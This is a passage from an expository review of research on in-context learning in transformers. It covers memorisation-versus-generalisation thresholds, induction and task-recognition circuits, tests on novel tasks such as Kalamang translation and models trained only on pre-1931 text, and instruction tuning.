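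The networks did better on new problems than the stored-set predictor, even when the researchers gave that predictor the best possible amount of blur. Imprecise memory therefore does not fully explain the result, although blurring neighbouring sets together would cover some of the gaps between them.

The threshold depends on the set-up. For a smaller network it was between 2,048 and 4,096 sets. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of multipliers, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the variety of possible sets grows exponentially with that number. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made the networks less accurate.

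### Four ways to continue a chain

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) trained networks to predict every token in a sequence, which is closer to training on text. It identified four main strategies that these networks can adopt, depending on the variety of the data and the length of training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used the same set-up in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* to find out how networks carry out each strategy and why they switch between them.

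The data come from Markov chains, which move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Gibson and colleagues drew K ten-state chains at random and generated each training sequence from one of them. They also tested the network on sequences from new chains.

A simpler case has two states and two stored chains, which move from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.9 and 0.1. A sequence comes from a new chain, which makes this move with probability 0.7. Suppose it has left state 1 for state 2 seven times out of ten and stayed in state 1 the other three times. A memorising predictor considers only the two stored chains. The odds in favour of the 0.9 chain are

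(0.9⁷ × 0.1³) / (0.1⁷ × 0.9³) = 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1

so it gives the next move to state 2 a probability of about 0.9. A generalising predictor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It predicts

(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.67

If the new chain moves to state 2 in 700 of 1,000 cases, the generalising predictor gives 0.70 and the memorising one still gives 0.9.

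The memorising predictor does better on the chains it has stored. If a sequence comes from the 0.9 chain and begins with two moves from state 1 to state 2, the memorising predictor assigns a probability of 0.89 to the next move from state 1 also going to state 2, while the generalising predictor assigns 0.75. Every training sequence comes from a stored chain, so the memorising predictor has the lower training loss.

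Each strategy also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs. Suppose every chain returns from state 2 to state 1 half the time. After a long sequence from the new chain, the four predictors give these probabilities of moving from state 1 to state 2, where the correct value is 0.70:

| Predictor | Method | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, single states | Uses the overall frequency of state 2 | 0.58 |
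| Generalising, pairs | Counts what followed state 1 earlier | 0.70 |
| Memorising, single states | Identifies a stored chain from overall frequencies | 0.90 |
| Memorising, pairs | Identifies a stored chain from its moves | 0.90 |

The memorising predictors agree here because the two stored chains are so different. With many stored chains, some have similar overall frequencies and differ only in their moves.

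### Memorising and inferring at the same time

"Memorising" is a slightly misleading name for these predictors, because they store a list of candidate chains rather than the training sequences. They use Bayes' rule to infer which chain produced a sequence, just as the ideal predictor of Xie and colleagues infers a concept. They can therefore handle a sequence that never occurred in training, as long as it comes from a stored chain. A predictor can thus rely on both memorisation and task inference.

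The generalising predictor is also Bayesian, but its prior covers every possible chain. Unlike a predictor that relies on recall, it can therefore arrive at a rule outside the stored set, such as the probability of 0.7.

This distinction resolves part of the dispute about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call their networks non-Bayesian above the threshold because the networks depart from the best predictor for the training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) that the same behaviour is Bayesian under the wider prior. The two groups agree about what the networks do but use the word "Bayesian" differently.

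Chan's networks memorised in a stricter sense, because they could give the stored label of a familiar character without using the context or inferring anything.

### The circuits behind the strategies

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers. Each layer had an attention block and a feedforward block, a small network that processes each position separately. To trace the circuits, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed.

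In both single-state strategies, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence. To generalise from pairs, the network uses an induction head that finds every earlier occurrence of the current state and averages the states that followed.

To memorise from pairs, the network uses a circuit that the researchers call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes into a task vector, and the last feedforward block combines this vector with the current state to produce a prediction:

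task vector = average of code(previous state, current state) over the sequence

prediction = decode(current state, task vector)

When the researchers moved the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain into a sequence produced by another, the network predicted the next state with the first chain's probabilities. The vector therefore carries information about which chain is in use. Simple decoders recovered the probability of each stored chain from the vector more successfully than they recovered the moves in the sequence, which is consistent with the network choosing from a list of stored chains.

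However, a circuit of this kind can also generalise. The researchers built a simplified network that could form task vectors but not induction heads. When the vector had about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of states, and the training data included enough different chains, the network predicted new chains almost as well as the best generalising predictor. The task vectors that other researchers found in language models therefore don't show that those models only recognise stored tasks.

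### Two thresholds

Early in training, networks use the overall frequencies of the states, almost regardless of K. What they do next depends on K:

| Number of training chains | Later course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises and never generalises from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It generalises from pairs, then gradually memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | It generalises from pairs, apparently for good |

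The lower threshold arises because whichever circuit predicts well first, the induction circuit or the memorising one, removes much of the error from which the other would have learned. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form for any number of chains above the threshold, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains and differing only in their random starting weights, some formed an induction circuit early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 training steps.

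To test this explanation, the researchers slowed the learning of the induction circuit without changing the network's design. The threshold roughly doubled, so it can't simply be the point at which the network has no capacity to memorise more chains. Giving the network the identity of the current chain sped up memorising and raised the threshold tenfold.

The induction circuit forms abruptly because its two attention layers are of little use without each other. Training still produces it because of small regularities in the data. In a random chain, for example, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the one that came just before the current state, so training weakly favours attention to the previous state in the first layer. When the researchers trained a simplified network on sequences without this regularity, that attention developed more slowly, as their theory predicted.

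Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, had already found a race of this kind in a network that learned labels for random items. The network switched from memorising labels to using the context when the number of items reached about 10,000. In their simplified version of the network, the circuit that uses the context learns at a rate proportional to the error that remains after memorising. If memorising removes all the error first, that circuit never forms. The time this circuit needs to form also depends exponentially on the starting weights, which explains why networks near the threshold end up in two distinct groups.

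The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. Gibson and colleagues measured how long a network generalised before its training loss fell below the best that a generalising predictor could achieve, which is possible only with some memorising. This time grew roughly in proportion to

1 / (7,000 − K)²

so halving the distance to the threshold makes generalisation last about four times as long. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no finite experiment can show that a network would never memorise. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that the networks memorised, gives about 5,000.

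In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the corresponding limit rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, until the vector was long enough to hold every pair. The limit fell tenfold when the researchers removed one hidden layer from the last feedforward block, but making the first block deeper hardly changed it. Converting a task vector into the right probabilities therefore seems harder than telling the chains apart.

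### Loss against complexity

The stored-set predictor has the lowest training loss, so it is puzzling that networks ever generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns, solve regression problems and classify items. In all three settings, the networks' predictions were close to those of a memorising predictor, a generalising predictor or a mixture of the two. The weight on the memorising predictor follows a formula for its log odds:

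log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

N is the amount of training, and the loss advantage is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is. The penalty depends on how much more complex the memorising predictor is, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's code and data. The memorising predictor needs a list of every training task, so its penalty grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the loss advantage and the network generalises. The loss advantage counts for more as training continues and can eventually outweigh the penalty, in which case the network memorises.

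Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, the loss advantage is 0.01 and the penalty is 10. The odds are even when √N is 1,000, so memorising takes over after a million training steps. More varied training tasks might double the penalty and halve the loss advantage, because a longer list of tasks leaves fewer gaps where the generalising predictor is wrong. Memorising then takes over after 16 million steps. If the loss advantage is close to zero, the network may keep generalising for longer than anyone would train it.

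The formula has only three adjustable constants, including one in the complexity penalty. The researchers fitted them to part of the data from 11 training runs, and the formula then predicted the networks' outputs very accurately at other numbers of tasks and training steps. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. With a smaller complexity penalty, it also fitted the finding that wider networks memorise more.

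A good fit doesn't establish that complexity is the cause, and Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a compressed program is only a rough guide to how hard the program is for a transformer to implement. The experiments on Markov chains also suggest that the speed at which a network can learn each strategy matters, because slowing one circuit's learning doubled the lower threshold without changing either predictor's loss or complexity.

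The studies' results also differ when the training tasks are very diverse. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, networks trained on more tasks than the threshold behaved more like ridge regression the longer they trained. On the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks drifted slowly towards memorising even when there were many tasks. The upper threshold for Markov chains might therefore mark where memorising becomes impossible, or only where it becomes too slow to observe.

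### How networks lose in-context learning

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that in-context learning can disappear as training continues. In transformers of several sizes, memorising replaced it while the training loss was still falling. A falling training loss therefore does not by itself show that a network is getting better at new tasks.

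*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigates the loss in small transformers trained on the same kind of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled characters and a third to be labelled, which was always another drawing of one of the first two. In one test, the researchers swapped the two labels, so that, for example, characters labelled 24 and 25 in training appeared as 25 and 24. A network that used the context would give the swapped label, and one that relied on memory would give the original. The networks gave the swapped label early in training and the original label later.

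However, the final networks used the context as well as memory. When the correct label was absent from the context, they did barely better than guessing. They chose whichever of the two labels in the context their weights associated with the character, regardless of which drawing it was next to. This hybrid strategy doesn't use the pairing of characters with labels that makes in-context learning possible.

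The hybrid strategy and in-context learning use the same second layer, which copies a label from the context to the output. Only the first layer changes. At first it connects each label to the character before it, and later each position attends mostly to itself.

This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When the researchers reshuffled the labels for every training sequence, memorising them was useless, but the networks still took much longer to start learning from the context. They learned quickly when the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had already adopted the hybrid strategy. The two strategies therefore help each other in the second layer but compete in the first. In-context learning never emerged in networks that had fully learned the hybrid strategy first.

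In-context learning lasted when the matching character in the context was the identical image rather than a different drawing of it. Identical images were easier to match, so the hybrid strategy no longer had an advantage. The same change also preserved in-context learning in a 12-layer transformer, although in-context learning had not completely faded in the comparison network by the end of training.

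Nguyen and Reddy attribute the decline of in-context learning to regularisation, the penalty on large weights. Once a network has memorised the labels, its context circuit no longer reduces the training loss much, so the penalty gradually shrinks the circuit's weights. In their one-layer transformer, in-context learning faded when the penalty was heavier on the attention weights than on the rest. The two explanations are compatible, but one suggests changing the data and the other suggests changing the training method.

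### From small networks to language models

The thresholds themselves can't be applied to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text. Translation might count as one task, one for each pair of languages, or many more. The amount of repetition also differs. At the lower threshold for Markov chains, 50,000 training steps include about 68,000 sequences from each chain, while a spelling convention on the web might appear in only a few documents. Rare conventions should therefore be harder for a language model to memorise than a chain was for these small networks.

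The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, since language models contain both induction heads and task vectors. However, Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had traced the full circuit behind task vectors in a large model. The best evidence about the data is the earlier experiment in which removing parallel structures from real training text weakened in-context learning. In *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) theorised that in-context learning comes from generalising to new sequences and topics, and supported this with experiments that included real language. Neither study varied the number of tasks in a large model's training text, which would be the most direct test.

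Evidence that language models lose in-context learning is weaker. Olsson and colleagues found that the benefit of a longer context didn't shrink later in training, but their measure is broad enough to miss a decline in the ability to fit new rules. Wang and colleagues found that recognising tasks competes with learning them. This competition and the change of induction heads into function-vector heads both resemble the shifts in small networks, but neither shows that a language model lost an ability it once had.

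Size may have opposite effects in the small-scale experiments and in language models. Larger networks memorised more in several of the experiments, while larger language models are better at learning reversed or arbitrary labels. This may be because the networks in the experiments were already large enough for the generalising circuit, so extra capacity mainly helped them memorise. By contrast, a small language model may not be able to learn from such labels at all.

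If a similar threshold exists in language, it probably differs between families of tasks. Most shift ciphers on the web use one of three shifts, so a model trained on web text would be well below any threshold for ciphers. This fits GPT-4's failure on the uncommon shifts. The same model could be above the threshold for word lists, which people write in thousands of forms.

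## Tests on tasks absent from the training text

Small networks trained on the right artificial data can learn to fit rules they have never seen. To test whether models trained on ordinary text can too, researchers need a task that the text doesn't contain. Benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compare models, are poor candidates because their questions and answers circulate on the web. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that contamination in widely used benchmarks ranges from 1% to 45%, and evidence that models do surprisingly well on datasets released before developers gathered the training text. Searching the training text for test items can miss those written in another form, as it could with GPT-3's arithmetic problems.

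Even an uncontaminated benchmark would usually do little to distinguish the competing explanations. For example, a review of a film released yesterday is new to the model, but classifying reviews by sentiment is a familiar task. The model could classify the review correctly through word statistics, task inference, composition or a learning algorithm.

Researchers have tried three ways to ensure that a task is new. They invent the materials, use a real language with almost no written record, or train a model only on text written before the task existed. Each method can fail, because invented strings may follow a familiar rule, descriptions of a rare language may enter later training data, and modern text may get into a historical collection.

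### Patterns in random tokens

Niu and colleagues tested the Pythia base models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Four of their tasks used randomly chosen tokens, so the training text almost certainly doesn't contain the prompts. In the simplest task, the prompt gives a random sequence followed by a target token, then random filler, then the sequence again. For example, the correct answer after "node yes Garlic mark, total crane, node yes Garlic" is "mark".

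With sequences of ten tokens and ten tokens of filler, the Pythia model with 410 million weights gave the right token 99.3% of the time. The model with 160 million weights managed 51.8%, and smaller ones stayed below 5%. The harder tasks gave more varied results, here for the largest Pythia model and a newer base model from Meta:

| Task | Pythia (12 billion weights) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) |
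|---|---|---|
| Copy the token that followed a ten-token sequence | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| The same, with a different ten-token gap inserted in each copy | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Give the first of four tokens | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Give the second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Give the third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Give the last | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| Give the label of whichever of two tokens appears | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| The same, among ten distracting tokens | 66.9% | 71.8% |

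If these models relied only on stored sequences, they should fail on every row. Their near-perfect copying refutes that version of recall. It is weaker evidence for a learning algorithm, because a new sequence of random tokens does not necessarily require a new rule. Names and phrases often repeat in ordinary text, so continuing a repetition is a familiar task. Task inference therefore also predicts success, and an induction head would be enough to do the copying.

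Picking one token out of four comes closer to a new rule. Each prompt contained solved examples such as "node yes mark crane -> yes;", from which a person would quickly see that the answer is the second token. Judged against the 25% accuracy expected from random choice, the largest Pythia model had learned almost nothing about the two middle positions. The first and last positions may be easier because the first token follows a semicolon and the last precedes an arrow, so a circuit that copies the token next to a punctuation mark could find them without any record of position. A general procedure for fitting rules should have handled all four positions about equally well.

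Niu and colleagues found that the differences between easy and hard versions of a task persisted as the Pythia models trained, and they think more training or larger models are unlikely to remove them. But a Llama model with only 1 billion weights scored 88.7% on copying with a gap, well above the largest Pythia model, which is a reason to be more cautious about that prediction. Something about the Llama model's training had closed much of the difference between the easy and hard versions, though the middle positions remained hard for every model they tested.

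### Common tokens and rare ones

Olsson and colleagues described induction heads as completing a repeated pattern regardless of which tokens it contains. Niu's team tested this by using rarer tokens in the copying task. A model's vocabulary is numbered roughly from common tokens to rare ones, because the program that builds the vocabulary adds the most frequent strings first. The team drew prompts from 51 successive blocks of about 1,000 tokens each. Accuracy fell towards the rarer blocks in models of every size, with a correlation of −0.76 in the largest.

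Models also learned to copy common tokens earlier in training than rare ones. The gap between common and rare tokens was widest around step 1,000 of 143,000, then narrowed, and stayed roughly constant after about step 20,000. The gap was similar in all models large enough to do the task.

Niu and colleagues describe in-context learning as a mixture of generalisation and dependence on the statistics of tokens. They conclude that it is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, meaning an exact procedure that works the same way on any symbols.

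The case against memorisation is strong, at least for copying, but the case against an algorithm depends on how exact an algorithm has to be. A single general procedure could make more mistakes on rare tokens, as with GPT-J's arithmetic on rare numbers. The experiment rules out flawless copying of arbitrary symbols, but it can't distinguish one imperfect general circuit from many circuits that each handle particular tokens.

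Frequency also can't be the whole explanation, because common whole words from a collection of English texts gave higher accuracy than any block of the vocabulary, including the block with the most frequent tokens. Many tokens in those blocks are word fragments or odd strings, which may be harder to copy regardless of their frequency.

### Swapped capitals

The researchers also used two tasks that combine a pattern in the prompt with knowledge from training. In one, the model had to translate common words after examples such as "cat -> Katze; owl -> Eule". The other was a counterfactual in which Canada and Germany had switched capitals. The prompt gave Canada's capital as Berlin, and the model had to name Germany's. The right answer, "Ottawa", appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model can't copy it, and the familiar association between Germany and Berlin points to the wrong answer.

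If the composition explanation is right, a model should be able to succeed by recalling Canada's capital and assigning it to Germany, but less reliably than it copies. The results fit this prediction. Translation improved gradually with model size and kept improving late in training, long after copying was nearly perfect. Performance on swapped capitals also developed late, and it fluctuated heavily between stages of training.

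The counterfactual test is weaker evidence than the random patterns. Niu and colleagues accept that the training text may contain what these two tasks require. A model might also answer "Ottawa" by picking, from the capitals associated with the two countries, the only one the prompt hasn't already used. The test shows that a prompt can override an association, but not how it does so. The same is true of the familiar tasks with altered rules that Wu and colleagues devised.

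### One grammar book

Translating a language that is almost absent from the web is a more natural kind of novel task. Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian Papua, has very little written text, but a linguist has compiled a dictionary and a 500-page grammar. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues created a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model is given materials like these in its prompt and must translate between Kalamang and English.

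Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* that the best model in an initial study scored 45.8 for translating into Kalamang on chrF, which measures the overlap of short letter sequences with a reference translation. A linguist who did the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire book, scored 59.1 in a later study. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), however, say in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* that both studies found models fell short of the human. The two-point difference between Gemini and the linguist is too small to show which was better, because the test had 50 short sentences and the standard deviation was about three points when Shaw's team ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

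A model that relied only on text stored from training should fail this test, because that text contained little or no Kalamang. It is harder to tell whether the successful models learned the grammar from the book's explanations or looked up words and imitated its example sentences.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, divided the book to find out. They put the translated examples in one part and the explanations in another, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that is also sensitive to word order:

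| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. The explanations raised the score when used on their own, perhaps only because they mention Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the score, and that the explanations added no significant further advantage.

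A prompt with a few examples selected for each word in the sentence could score higher than one containing the whole book. These shorter prompts averaged about 800 words, compared with nearly 100,000 for the book, and scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang. We would expect this result if the model mostly finds similar examples and adapts them, as the looser versions of induction heads would.

The scoring also makes it hard to tell whether the model had learned any grammar. The Kalamang word for fish is "sor", which becomes "sorat" when the fish is the object of the sentence. A model that copied "sor" from a word list would still get credit for the matching letters, even if it had not learned the rule for the ending. In addition, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on the book's example sentences, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini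 with the whole book.

Gemini did make some use of grammar presented in another form. Aycock's team asked it to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged. It did best when given the examples plus a list of the language's standard features, such as its word order, scoring up to three points higher than with the examples alone. The book's explanations may therefore have been in an unhelpful form, since their author wrote them for linguists rather than learners.

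### Other languages and other models

Later work mostly supports the finding about examples. In Shaw and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 when translating into Kalamang without any materials, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. The last two scores are too close to tell apart. *Back to School* (2024) is a partial exception. Adding the grammar book to a word list and a set of sentences lowered the score for translating into Kalamang from 13.2 to 12.2, but raised it from 4.4 to 13.9 in the other direction. But the book also contained many examples, so its explanations may not have caused the gain.

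Translating into English is a less demanding test than translating into Kalamang. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) points out that a model which knows English well can build a sensible sentence from the meanings of the source words. The model has no such knowledge of Kalamang to help it translate in the other direction.

Shaw's team also tested Kanuri, a language with millions of speakers in Central Africa but few digital resources. They digitised a Kanuri grammar themselves, so it wasn't in the models' training text. On one set of fairly complex sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with a dictionary and the grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's example sentences. A linguist with the dictionary and the grammar scored 19.3. Native speakers rarely preferred any of these translations to those of another native speaker. The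 linguist's low score suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the task of translating with a grammar, so a model's failure to benefit from one isn't clear evidence that it can't learn rules.

Petty and colleagues removed the example sentences. They generated pairs of artificial languages with new vocabularies, put the complete rules and word pairs in the prompt, and asked the model to translate one sentence. One of their illustrations uses English and Japanese. A rule places the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, and other rules pair "the box" with "hako wo" and "open" with "akemasu". Together they turn "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

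Only exact translations counted as correct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from dozens of rules to thousands, and less steeply as the sentences got longer. Adding verb endings for person and number affected accuracy more than changing the word order, which made little difference. Most mistakes were wrong, missing or untranslated words.

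Petty and colleagues take these results as evidence that models can use descriptions of a language without parallel sentences, contrary to what Aycock's team had found. Both findings can be right, because GPT-5 is a newer model with extensive later training, and the artificial grammars consist of exact rules rather than prose written for linguists. The results support composition, but they don't test whether a model can infer rules from examples, because the prompt contained the rules and GPT-5 only had to apply them.

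GPT-5 did best when the target language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew, and it got nothing exactly right when the Hebrew included vowel marks. No purely rule-based account predicts this effect of alphabet. The grammar was of the same kind each time, so GPT-5 seems to have had trouble producing unfamiliar strings even when the prompt contained the correct ones. Pythia's difficulty in copying rare tokens looks like a simpler case of the same problem.

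### A model trained on text from before 1931

The models in all these tests had learned from modern text, which contains grammar exercises, puzzles and many invented codes. A stricter test uses a model trained only on text written before a whole field existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

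Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so Python programming should be new to this model apart from the English and arithmetic involved. Levine and colleagues trained a series of such "vintage" models with increasing amounts of computation, and paired each with a modern model of the same design trained on web text, which includes code. They tested both kinds on HumanEval, in which a model completes short Python functions from descriptions, and included randomly chosen Python functions in each prompt as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right.

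The four explanations make different predictions here:

- **Recall:** A model with only stored text and statistics from before 1931 should fail, apart from what it can copy from the prompt.
- **Task inference:** If a model can only select tasks from its training text, it should also fail, since none of them is programming.
- **Composition:** The model should manage short programs that need only operations it knows, such as adding two numbers or reversing a step.
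- **A learning algorithm:** The model should work out the rules of Python from the examples and write programs that differ substantially from them.

The vintage models solved some problems and improved slowly but steadily with scale, though they remained far behind their modern counterparts. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. This roughly matches what the composition explanation predicts. The results count against the strong form of the learning-algorithm explanation at this scale, although the models must have picked up some Python conventions from the prompt to write any valid code.

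The large gap suggests that most of models' programming skill comes from code in their training text. Other differences between the two training texts, such as the many transcription errors in scanned books, could also contribute. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. But talkie performed about as well as its twin on tests of numeracy and basic language understanding, so poor transcription probably explains only part of the gap in programming.

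### One changed character

The most interesting success involved a shift cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message with a shift of 5, and the task was to write the function that decodes it. The central part of the encoding function, which handles one letter at a time, is

`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

The encoding line numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5 to a letter's number (wrapping round to 0 after 25), and turns the result back into a letter. For example, "y" is number 24, and adding 5 gives 29, which wraps round to 3, the number for "d". Decoding "d" means calculating 3 − 5 = −2, which wraps round to 24, the number for "y". The model repeated the encoding line but changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus.

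Levine and colleagues say this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. Books from before 1931 teach that subtraction undoes addition, and many describe ciphers. The model may have combined that knowledge with copying, which would be composition across two very different kinds of text.

However, a test that allows 100 attempts can also reward luck. Suppose a model simply copies the encoding function, but at the plus sign it gives a probability of 2% to a minus, which already occurs elsewhere in the line. The chance that at least one of 100 independent copies contains the right change, and no other, is

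1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

A better test would compare the probability of the minus sign when the prompt asks for a decoding function and when it asks for a second encoding function. If only the request to decode raised that probability, the model would be using the relation between the two functions. Varying the number of example functions would also help separate learning from copying, because a model that infers the rules of Python should benefit from examples it can't adapt directly.

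### Text from after the cutoff

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction, but their own tests show that some later text got through. A scanned book may carry the wrong date, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes. The team filtered the collection with a program that searches for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, still named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-weight model also reproduced some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

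Most modern knowledge does seem to be missing. The researchers measured the model's loss per byte on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, where a higher loss means the model predicted the text less well. Loss increased for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Occasional leaks of later text could still matter greatly for a question about Roosevelt, which a single sentence can answer. They matter less for Python, since a few stray lines of code would hardly teach a model to program. Any leaked code would also inflate the vintage models' scores, which were low anyway. Testing the models without example functions in the prompt would be a useful check, because a model that had never encountered Python shouldn't be able to write it unaided.

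Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent leaks more thoroughly. In *A Language Model from 1913*, they trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editorial credits, all of which can reveal something about the present. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 had sometimes written "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues acknowledge that removing every leak is still difficult.

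Stricter limits on the training text leave a model less to learn from, which makes its failures harder to interpret. On the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, compared with 55.8% for talkie and 50.8% for the largest version of GPT-2. If a model this weak can't write Python, the reason may be a lack of general ability rather than a limit on what models can learn from next-token prediction.

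Larger vintage models would therefore make a better test. Levine and colleagues planned to release one comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to GPT-3.5. *Chronologic* (2026), a September test of how well models represent the past, still used the 13-billion-weight version. If a larger model's correct programs were still only small edits of its examples, composition and copying would still be enough to explain them. Longer programs that resemble nothing in the prompt would be much stronger evidence that training on text can produce a general ability to learn new rules.

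## Instructions without examples, and what later training adds

The vintage models had example programs in their prompts. People more often give a language model only an instruction, such as "Translate 'elephant' into Indonesian", and expect an answer. This is a separate puzzle, because continuing the pattern in a few-shot prompt means doing the task, but the natural continuation of an instruction may be another instruction. On a school worksheet, the next line would probably be "Translate 'tiger' into Indonesian". *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a request for a tiramisu recipe leads to a request for a cake recipe. A model that responds like this may still be able to write the tiramisu recipe.

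### Wording that makes an answer likely

Suppose a base model gives an 80% probability that the instruction about the elephant comes from a worksheet without answers, and 20% that it comes from a page where someone answers it. Suppose also that "gajah" has a 1% chance of coming next on the worksheet and a 60% chance on the other page. Then

p(gajah) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.13

Now the user adds "Answer:", which is twenty times as likely on the page with answers. The odds of that page rise from 1 to 4 to 5 to 1, and

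p(gajah) = 0.17 × 0.01 + 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.50

The model's Indonesian is equally good in both cases. The extra word only changes what kind of document the text seems to belong to. GPT-2 produced summaries after "TL;DR:" for the same reason, which is probably also why "Let's think step by step" makes a worked solution more likely.

The model also has to learn which task an instruction describes. Some of the unlabelled tasks in ordinary text come with instructions, such as textbook exercises with solutions and forum requests with replies. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced a model called T0, points out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, the same kind of data a developer would collect to train a question-answering system. A base model may therefore have been trained directly on some tasks without anyone planning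 it.

An instruction can also name a new combination of steps. "Translate 'elephant' into Indonesian, reverse the spelling and write it in capitals" specifies the operations, so the model doesn't have to infer them from examples, though it still has to carry them out.

### Training on instructions and answers

Base models follow bare instructions unreliably. Developers usually deal with this through instruction tuning, which trains the base model further on instructions paired with good answers:

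loss = average of −log p(next token of the answer | instruction and answer so far)

Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction, except that only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. The main difference from pretraining is that every instruction in the tuning text is followed by an answer, so a model that gives a high probability to a second instruction there has a high loss.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested whether instruction tuning helps with kinds of task that are not in the tuning data. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 groups, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Before testing a base model of 137 billion weights on one group, they tuned it only on the others. With no examples in the prompt and the best template for each dataset, the tuned model,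 FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. The tuning used about 250 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the base model's training data.

Copies of the model tuned on the same data without instructions did substantially worse, so practice on many tasks doesn't fully explain FLAN's improvement. FLAN gained little on tasks that already consisted of finishing a sentence or paragraph, beating its base model on only three of seven such datasets. We would expect this if tuning mainly makes a model answer instead of continuing the prompt, since in these tasks the continuation is the answer. However, tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at tasks left out of the tuning data. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity.

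T0, with 11 billion weights, matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four kinds of task it had not been tuned on. Volunteers wrote the instructions used in its tuning, in many styles. Training on more wordings of each task raised its typical accuracy and made it less sensitive to how a prompt was phrased.

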